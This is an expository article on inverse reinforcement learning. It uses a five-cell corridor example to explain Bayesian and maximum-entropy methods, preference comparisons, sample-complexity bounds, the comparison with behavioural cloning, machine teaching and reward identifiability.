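# Learning Rewards from Demonstrations: Sample Efficiency and the Case for Choosing the Data

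## What it means to learn a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, a way of acting that collects a high total reward. In IRL, an expert, who may be a person or another program, performs the task, and an algorithm called the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

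Learning a reward from behaviour is useful because most rewards are hard to write down. Chess is an easy case, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody has a ready formula. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving, where a driver wants several things at once and cannot easily say how much of one to give up for another.

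Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences for Google Maps, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million trips. The drivers were making those trips anyway, so their demonstrations took almost no extra effort. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) start from a harder case, where each demonstration takes scarce human time and the risky situations that matter most rarely appear in data from people's ordinary activity.

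### Rewards, policies and values

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The task also includes a reward function $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

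A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the trajectory's return is its discounted sum of rewards. The value of a policy in a state is the return it can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the $t$-th step. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed at $a$ and the policy in charge afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state. A star marks its values, and they satisfy the Bellman equation,

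$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

so that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of carrying on as well as possible. Regret is the shortfall $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, worked out with the true reward: how much the expert's own standards would dock the learner's policy.

### A corridor of five cells

A very small task shows most of the difficulties. Five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. The expert can step left, step right or stay put, and every action has its intended effect. The episode ends when the expert reaches either end. Arriving in cell 5 gives a reward of 1, which the learner knows. Arriving in cell 1 gives a reward of $x$, positive or negative, which the learner has to infer. Everything else, including staying put, gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expert is exactly optimal. The expert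 receives rewards on arrival, as in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), so a reward one step away is not discounted, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.81.

Put the expert in cell 4. The expert steps right, the episode ends, and that is the whole demonstration.

A learner can work out which values of $x$ make this step optimal. Stepping right collects 1 at once, so $Q^*(4, \text{right}) = 1$. Walking left to cell 1 takes three steps and is worth $0.81x$, while stepping left and then turning back to cell 5 also takes three steps and is worth 0.81. Hence $Q^*(4, \text{left}) = 0.81 \times \max(1, x)$. Staying put delays whatever comes next by a turn, which reduces its value by a tenth. Right is therefore the best action exactly when $0.81x \le 1$, or when $x$ is at most about 1.23. One step by an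 optimal expert rules out every larger value, but it fits $x = 1$ and $x = -100$ equally well.

### Inferring the reward or copying the actions

The IRL problem is to infer the reward from an environment, a discount, a set of demonstrations and an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. The last input is easy to overlook. In the corridor example it was exact optimality, and without that assumption the step to the right would have proved nothing about $x$.

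Behavioural cloning does not make this assumption. It treats the demonstrations as a labelled data set and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. It does not infer a reward, and it needs neither a model of the dynamics nor an expert who is good at the task. From the corridor demonstration it would learn to step right in cell 4, but it would have no basis for choosing an action in cell 2. An IRL learner that settled on $x = 0$ could plan a route from cell 2 as easily as from cell 4, though the expert might not take that route.

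The usual argument for inferring the reward is that it remains useful when the environment changes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task, because a learner that has it can compute a new policy for the changed environment. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), even a slight change, such as a different noise level in the dynamics, is likely to make a copied policy unusable. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a common case, in which a robot learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then has to work in the physical world.

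Economists reached the same position independently. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so it is hard to extrapolate the effect of a cut from past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated how owners with those preferences would behave under other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Copying past behaviour could not have produced this forecast. However, its accuracy depends on whether the preferences were estimated correctly. Every argument from transfer has the same limitation, because it is the true reward that carries over to a new setting, and the learner has only an estimate of it.

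### Experts who make mistakes

Exact optimality is a brittle assumption. Suppose the expert in cell 4 waits for one turn and then steps right. No value of $x$ explains this, since waiting only shrinks a reward that was there for the taking, and a learner that assumes perfection has to reject every hypothesis it holds. People hesitate and slip all the time, so most methods allow for error. The commonest device is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks actions with probability

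$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how close to optimal the expert is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches perfection. In cell 4 of the corridor with $x = 0$, the Q-values of right, stay and left are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. For an expert with $\beta = 10$, the formula gives these actions probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, so a wasted turn is no longer surprising. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer, which is roughly how people err, but the formula also assumes that the expert's mistakes have no other pattern. Papers in this area generally assume $\beta$ is known, as Bajgar and colleagues do.

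Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, uses this formula to weigh rewards against one another. It begins with a prior $p(r)$, a probability for each candidate reward before any data. The likelihood is the probability that an expert with reward $r$ would have taken the actions in the data $D$, and Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_r(a \mid s).$$

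Suppose the only candidates in the corridor are $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, equally likely at the start, and the expert again has $\beta = 10$. A step right from cell 4 has probability 66% if $x = 0$ and about 0.2% if $x = 2$, so seeing it raises the posterior for $x = 0$ to 99.7%. If the candidates are instead $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$, the step is equally likely under both, and the posterior stays at one half each. The output is thus a probability distribution over rewards, which shows the learner what is still uncertain. A learner that only has to act can use the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward, which Ramachandran and Amir proved has the lowest expected regret. The method requires a lot of computation, because checking a candidate means working out its Q-values, in effect solving the task again. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer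 (2022) knew of the method being shown to work only in fairly simple environments.

Maximum-entropy IRL gives a single reward instead of a spread. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average counts. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes this turns out to be

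$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting means raising the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than the model does, lowering it in the opposite case, and repeating until the counts agree. If outcomes are uncertain, this version leans towards gambles, because it counts the environment's randomness as entropy too. The later maximum causal entropy version counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, and Rawat and Rust show that it nearly coincides with a model economists had been estimating since the 1980s.

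The Boltzmann expert weighs actions one at a time, while the maximum-entropy expert weighs whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The Boltzmann expert takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas the maximum-entropy expert takes each route a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues also compared the models on 12 weeks of location records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, fitting them to a fifth of the usable trips and testing them on the other 7,403. The maximum-entropy model's predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of their distance, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model's advantage of 1.5 percentage points over the Boltzmann model is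 statistically reliable but small. Both models beat the fastest-route rule, which assumes that drivers only want to save time, by more than that.

### Comparisons

Some tasks are beyond the people whose preferences matter. Someone who cannot fly a drone through a gap can still tell a clean flight from a clumsy one. A comparison, a human's statement of which of two trajectories or answers is better, is for this reason the other main source of data about rewards. The standard model of such judgements carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the returns of two trajectories, the probability that the human prefers $A$ is

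$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(A))}{\exp(\beta\, G(A)) + \exp(\beta\, G(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B)))}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with returns in place of Q-values. With $\beta = 1$, an option whose return is 1 higher has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose return is 3 higher has a 95% chance. As with demonstrations, the learner chooses the reward that makes the recorded judgements most probable.

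Suppose a judge with $\beta = 1$ compares two walks out of cell 4, one going right to cell 5 with a return of 1, and the other going left to cell 1 with a return of $0.81x$. The judge prefers the walk to the right 73% of the time if $x = 0$, and 97% of the time if $x = -3$. The judge's answers therefore give evidence about how bad cell 1 is, even though an optimal expert would not walk there in either case. Gleave and Toyer argue more generally that comparisons can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, but take more mental effort to answer. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a comparison generally yields less information per query than a demonstration does. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) develops a method for learning from both kinds of data at once.

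With any kind of data, what a learner can achieve depends on how much data it needs for a good enough estimate, what even unlimited data can determine, and which data it asks for. In the corridor, one demonstration from cell 4 is as informative as a thousand, because an optimal expert does the same thing every time. However many demonstrations the learner sees from cell 4, they give an upper limit on $x$ but no lower limit. The learner could instead ask the expert to start in another cell.

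## How many demonstrations are needed

The number of demonstrations needed depends mostly on whether the learner must produce every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, one such reward, or only a policy that does about as well as the expert. Known bounds for these targets differ by many orders of magnitude, but they are not all in the same units. Some are in whole trajectories, some are in single expert actions, and the largest are in environment steps, which need no expert.

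### Every reward that fits

Suppose the optimal expert in the corridor steps right from each of cells 2, 3 and 4. Cell 2 gives the tightest limit on $x$. A step left from there would collect $x$ at once, while the walk to cell 5 is worth 0.81, so $x$ is at most 0.81. Every value up to that limit fits the expert's behaviour equally well, an ambiguity discussed in the next section. These values form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal in the given environment. A learner that returns the whole set does not have to guess which reward is the true one.

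Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes to estimate this set. Their tasks have $S$ states and $A$ actions and last for $H$ steps, without discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both the rewards and the dynamics may change from step to step. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

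$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] - L_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\right]$$

for some values $V$ and some losses $L \ge 0$. To build such a reward, choose any value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step. The first two terms reward an action with the difference between the value of the state it leaves and the average value of the states it leads to, which makes all actions equally good. Subtracting a loss from the actions the expert never takes then leaves the expert's own actions optimal. The learner has to find out only two things to use this recipe: which actions the expert never takes, and where each action leads. How often the expert takes the other actions makes no difference, since an optimal expert takes only optimal ones.

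An estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ will differ a little from the true set $\mathcal{R}$. Metelli and colleagues measure the difference with the Hausdorff distance:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \inf_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r, \hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} d(r, \hat r)\right\}$$

Here $d$ is the largest gap between two rewards at any state, action and step. The distance between the two sets is the largest $d$ from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. A learner that put the upper limit on $x$ at 0.85 instead of 0.81 would be off by 0.04. The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

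### The cost of the whole set

The learner in this analysis has a simulator. It names a state, an action and a step, and receives a sampled next state together with an action that the expert would take in the named state. On the hardest tasks, any PAC algorithm needs an expected number of queries of at least the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is typical of estimating a probability by sampling, where halving the error takes four times the data. $SAH$ is the number of next-state distributions, one for every state, action and step. The other $H^2$ arises because a mistake about where an action leads can affect all the rewards that follow, up to $H$ of them. The learner must therefore know each distribution $H$ times more accurately, which takes $H^2$ times the samples. If the dynamics are the same at every step,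 the learner can pool its samples across steps, which removes one factor of $H$.

Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples, since reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 to the bracket. The bracket includes $S$ because the feasible set contains a reward for every choice of $V$, and the estimated dynamics must be accurate enough for the worst choice. The proof uses tasks in which each action the expert avoids makes about half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with $S$, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to $S$.

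For a grid of 7 by 7 cells with five actions (four moves and staying put), ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ is 24.5 million and the bracket is $3 + 49 = 52$, so the product is about 1.3 billion. The theorem's constants reduce this to a lower bound of about 270,000 queries. Strictly, the theorem covers only horizons of at least 12 and failure probabilities of at most 1/32, but with $H = 12$ and $\delta = 0.03$ the bound is still about 480,000. Metelli and colleagues give an upper bound for uniform sampling, a simple method that queries every state, action and step equally often until its error bars are small enough. For the same grid, this bound is of the order of $10^{11}$ queries. The two bounds grow in the same way, up to logarithms, but for this grid they range from a few hundred thousand to a hundred billion queries.

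All of these queries go towards learning the dynamics. The lower bound assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, and Metelli and colleagues count questions to the expert separately. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one question per state and step is enough, which is 490 questions in the grid, or 49 if the expert's policy does not change from step to step. An expert who sometimes randomises between equally good actions requires more questions, because the learner must keep asking until it is confident that the expert never takes the actions it has not seen. If the expert takes each of its actions at least 10% of the time, their bound is about 1,700 expert answers. This bound does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$, but it grows without limit as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer. A learner with a good map or a trusted simulator can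 therefore skip nearly all of the queries in the headline figure, but it still needs the expert's answers, which take up human time.

The lower bound holds for every method of choosing queries, including those that adapt to earlier answers. Uniform sampling already matches the bound's growth, so when the target is the whole feasible set, choosing queries more carefully can save little more than constant and logarithmic factors on the worst tasks. The case for choosing the data therefore has to rest on easier tasks or smaller targets.

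Restricting the rewards, which many methods do for simplicity, can even make the set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues give a two-step example in which rewards depend only on the state. The expert's action is very slightly more likely than the alternative to lead to the left room instead of the right room, so the left room must be worth at least as much as the right. If the estimated dynamics err slightly in the other direction, the learner concludes the opposite, and its set is at a distance of at least 1 from the true set, however small the error. If rewards could also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action would compensate for the error.

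### One reward, or a tolerance for near misses

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the smaller target of finding one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Their hard tasks have $n$ states and two actions. The expert always takes the action that leads to every state with equal probability. The other action's probabilities are slightly uneven, in a different way in each task, and each task has a reward that fits it and none of the others. The learner observes a trajectory and must identify the task that produced it. If the trajectory is shorter than roughly $n \log n$ steps, the learner is wrong at least half the time. For 49 states, the paper's formula gives 18 steps, compared with hundreds of thousands of queries for the whole feasible set. Metelli and colleagues describe this bound as a number of trajectories,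 but the proof counts steps. Here too, the learner knows the expert's policy from the start and uses the steps to learn the dynamics.

Learning a reward takes more demonstrations when the expert's action is only slightly better than the alternative. With 7 states and a margin of 0.0032 between the two actions (on a scale where the absolute rewards sum to 1), the bound is about 370 steps, and halving the margin roughly quadruples it. Komanduru and Honorio ran five existing IRL methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, on simulated tasks with the 0.0032 margin. With sample sizes near or below the bound, every method found a suitable reward in fewer than half of the trials.

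Both analyses list the states one by one, which is impossible in a task such as driving. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) asked whether it helps to assume that rewards and dynamics are linear combinations of $d$ known features. This assumption often removes the number of states from bounds in reinforcement learning, but it does not do so for the feasible set. The number of expert answers must still grow in proportion to $S$, even if the expert always acts the same way and will answer about any state. Part of the difficulty is that the set has a sharp boundary, which a single answer can move. In the corridor, a learner that has seen cells 3 and 4 puts the limit on $x$ at 1, and one more answer, from cell 2, moves it to 0.81.

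Lazzati and colleagues replace the hard edge with a measure of how badly a reward fits. If $J^*(r)$ is the best expected return under reward $r$ and $J^E(r)$ is the expert's own expected return under it, the reward's non-compatibility is

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r).$$

In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin worth 1, a cake worth 0.99 and a bad soup worth −1, and takes the muffin. A candidate reward that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 is nearly right, and its non-compatibility is 0.01. A candidate that gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1 has a non-compatibility of 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates and doesn't distinguish between them. However, a reward that is badly wrong can also have low non-compatibility. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, because an expert who always eats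 the muffin reveals nothing about how the other two compare.

CATY-IRL, the algorithm built on this measure, decides whether a candidate reward's non-compatibility is below a chosen threshold. It estimates $J^E$ from demonstrations and $J^*$ from its own exploration, so the two kinds of data have separate bounds. With $d$ features, it needs on the order of $\frac{H^3 d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ expert trajectories and $\frac{H^5 d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ exploration episodes, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error in the return. Neither bound depends on the number of states. For ten steps, five features, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a twentieth of the range of possible returns), the bounds are about 15,000 expert trajectories and 4 million exploration episodes, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

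For tasks whose states can be listed, Lazzati and colleagues also proved a lower bound on exploration. When the learner must be ready to judge any reward, the bracket is $S + \log(1/\delta)$, as in the bound for the feasible set. When it has to judge only one reward, named in advance, the bracket is only $\log(1/\delta)$, which makes the bound about 17 times smaller in the 49-cell grid.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a longer treatment, extends the method to experts whose suboptimality lies in a known range, with the same growth in the exploration needed. For a learner that cannot explore and has only a fixed batch of recorded behaviour, the bound is divided by the probability of the rarest situation the data cover. If that situation comes up in one trajectory out of a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger than if it came up in every trajectory. This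 gives a measure of how much the shortage of risky situations that Bajgar and colleagues complain of increases the bound.

### A policy as good as the expert's

Many users of IRL only want good behaviour in the environment where the expert acted. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same return whatever the weights are. The learner can then estimate the expert's average counts and look for a policy that matches them, without settling which weights are right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for this approach. With $n$ expert trajectories, and features and weights scaled so that every return lies between −1 and 1, the learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

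$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $v$ is the total variance of the feature counts from one expert trajectory to the next, and is at most 1.

The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. At 95% confidence and with $v = 1$, about 220 trajectories guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.5, and about 3,500 guarantee at most 0.1. A consistent expert reduces the number considerably. With $v = 0.01$, about 400 trajectories guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. These are still worst-case figures, and real tasks can require fewer trajectories. They make it less surprising that Ziebart and colleagues could fit a useful model of taxi routes across a whole city to about 1,850 trips, or that learners sometimes imitate a consistent expert from a few dozen trajectories. The previous calculation gave a billion because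 it required certainty about every possible reward in an unknown environment. Matching feature counts does not provide that certainty, and its guarantee assumes the dynamics are known.

### Errors that fall as 1/n

In earlier guarantees for IRL, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of $1/n$ for two kinds of error, so the same reduction requires ten times as many.

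They model the expert much as maximum causal entropy IRL does, as someone who trades off reward against the randomness of their own choices, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the learner picks the weights $\theta$ under which the recorded behaviour is least suboptimal. Beyond a minimum number of trajectories, and with probability $1-\delta$, the squared error in the weights satisfies

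$$\|\hat\theta - \theta_\star\|^2 \lesssim \frac{d_\star \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/n^2$. The norm on the left counts an error in proportion to its effect on behaviour. The effective dimension $d_\star$ equals $d/\beta$ when actions have certain outcomes and the expert fits the model, and can be larger otherwise. The same rate holds for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. If the expert does not fit the model, the rate applies to the excess over the best fit that the features allow.

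The faster $1/n$ rate comes from the curvature of the loss. The learner minimises a loss computed from the expert's average feature counts in the data. Those averages have an error $\Delta$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and tilts the loss slightly. If the true loss is shaped like a bowl, a small tilt moves the lowest point by a distance proportional to $\Delta$. The true loss rises by at most that distance times the tilt, so the rise is at most proportional to $\Delta^2$, or $1/n$. Without using the curvature, we can only bound the rise by an amount proportional to the tilt itself, which gives $1/\sqrt{n}$.

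The theorem assumes that any change in the weights changes behaviour, so that the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum. An exactly optimal expert in the corridor breaks this assumption, because it acts identically for every $x$ below 0.81 and the loss is flat there. The expert's occasional mistakes make the reward measurable. The theorem also requires features chosen in advance. Unlike some earlier results on recovering the weights, it does not require the expert to visit every state.

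Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a lower bound showing that no method can do much better under these conditions. Even if the true weights are known in advance to lie in some tiny neighbourhood, there is an expert in that neighbourhood for whom the squared error is at least a constant times $d/(\beta n)$, with probability at least one half. When outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model, this matches the upper bound up to logarithms. When outcomes are random, there can be a gap between the two bounds. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood might close it, but the resulting optimization problem may have many false minima. It is still not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

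The fast rate is less impressive for the quantities people usually care about. It applies to the squared error in the weights, so the error itself still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee on the learner's return in the previous subsection also has a term in $1/\sqrt{n}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present no experiments, so how soon the rate sets in on practical problems still has to be tested.

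### Does inferring the reward take less data than copying?

The known rates do not support a general rule that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. One might expect such a rule because the reward is, according to Ramachandran and Amir, the most succinct description of a task, and because an IRL learner has access to the environment, which behavioural cloning does without. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their result with *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), which shows that cloning by maximum likelihood also achieves a $1/n$ rate. That rate is for the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, another measure of the difference between distributions, which is never larger than the KL divergence. The error is of the order of $d/n$ both for a policy described by $d$ features and,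 when outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model, for a reward described by $d$ features.

Cloning and IRL differ in $d$. In the 49-cell grid, a policy with no structure has four free probabilities in each cell, or 196 in all, while the reward might depend on three features, such as distance to the goal, rough ground and danger. If the rates held with a constant of 1, reaching an error of 0.05 would take 60 trajectories with the reward features and 3,920 with the unstructured policy. But cloning can also have the smaller $d$. A driver may follow a simple habit, such as always staying in the right-hand lane, that a few policy features capture but no combination of the chosen reward features explains. IRL then converges quickly to the wrong behaviour.

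Cloning is a special case of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximum-likelihood cloning over a class of policies gives the same answer as their IRL method over the rewards $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$, with one reward for each policy $\pi$ in the class. IRL can therefore need fewer demonstrations than cloning only if it restricts the rewards better than cloning restricts the policies, or if it uses the dynamics.

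Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, go in the opposite direction and use cloning as the first stage of IRL. They estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood and then convert it into a reward,

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(s')\right],$$

where any function $f$ of the state gives a reward that fits, and a least-squares rule picks one. Their bound on the error in the reward follows from the error in the cloned policy. In this method, then, the expert's demonstrations go entirely towards copying, and the step from policy to reward uses only the environment.

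Using the dynamics does give IRL an advantage in long tasks. A copied policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes a larger mistake. Max Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of cloning methods, this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that a learner which matches feature counts avoids this problem if the true reward is a combination of its features and the demonstrations are enough to estimate the feature averages accurately. Such a learner checks where its policy leads and can plan a way back. So IRL can need far less data than copying when the reward has a short description, or when the task is long and mistakes compound, but there is no reason to expect a saving otherwise.

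### Demonstrations picked by someone who knows the reward

Nearly all the bounds so far on the number of demonstrations assume that the expert's trajectories arrive at random, but a teacher who knows the reward could choose them. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes (2012) gave an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations for an IRL learner. They also turned the algorithm into instructions for human teachers, who then chose better examples. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum (2019) recast the selection as a set-cover problem, where the goal is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible.

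The set-cover version works as follows. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted feature counts that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal expert who takes $a$ when $b$ was available reveals that

$$w \cdot \left(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\right) \ge 0.$$

Each such inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights. The full optimal policy implies many inequalities, but most are redundant because others already imply them. The teacher removes the redundant ones and then looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that covers the rest. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so in practice the teacher repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most uncovered inequalities.

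In the corridor with $x = 0$, the limit on $x$ from cell 2 implies the looser limits from cells 3 and 4, so the smallest teaching set is a single demonstration that starts in cell 2. If the starting cell is random, each demonstration has a one-in-three chance of starting there, so the learner needs three demonstrations on average. With $x = 1.1$, the expert goes left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 4. The teacher then needs two demonstrations, one from cell 3 and one from cell 4, which together place $x$ between 1 and 1.23. With random starts, it takes 4.5 demonstrations on average to include both.

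The gap between chosen and random demonstrations widens as the task grows. If the corridor has 49 cells between the ends and $x = 0$ again, the cell next to the left end still gives the tightest limit, so matching one chosen demonstration takes 49 random ones on average. This comparison, like the others, depends on the target. A learner that only has to act well and happens to guess $x = 0$ needs no demonstrations.

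This kind of teacher already knows the reward, so the minimum teaching set is a benchmark, not a practical way to collect data. However a learner chooses its demonstrations, it needs at least that many from an optimal expert to establish the same limits on the reward. But a learner can sometimes find the decisive cell without knowing $x$. If it suspects $x$ is small, it can work out from the corridor's layout alone that a demonstration starting beside the left end would be the most informative, and request it.

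## Why unlimited demonstrations in one environment leave the reward undetermined

Collecting more demonstrations reduces sampling error, the error from seeing only some of the expert's choices. It cannot distinguish between two rewards that would make the expert behave identically. In the corridor, a million demonstrations from cell 4 would fit every $x$ up to about 1.23, just as one does. The reward is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out.

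*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) splits IRL into two stages. In the first, the learner counts how often the expert takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state. If every action keeps recurring in every state, these frequencies converge to the expert's true policy and the true dynamics. In the second, the learner takes both as known exactly and works out which rewards would produce that policy. Any ambiguity in the second stage therefore remains no matter how much data the learner collects in the first.

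### The rewards that make a policy optimal

For an exactly optimal expert, Ng and Russell answered the second-stage question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let the vector $R$ list the reward for arriving in each state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and $P_\pi$ the same matrix when the expert's policy picks the actions. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

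$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The inverse matrix equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which covers all future steps under the expert's policy and discounts each later one. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the value of arriving in each state, including the rewards the expert collects afterwards. Multiplying that by $P_a$ gives the Q-value of $a$. So the condition means that the expert could not gain in any state by deviating from the policy for one step.

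If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same and the left side is zero, so the zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment. The condition is also linear with no constant term, so if a reward fits, any positive multiple of it fits as well. Suppose the learner in the corridor did not know the reward $y$ for arriving in cell 5. A step right from cell 4 would then show only that $y$ is at least 0 and at least $0.81x$. The pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy both inequalities form a wedge with its tip at $x = y = 0$. The limit of 1.23 on $x$ came from knowing that $y = 1$.

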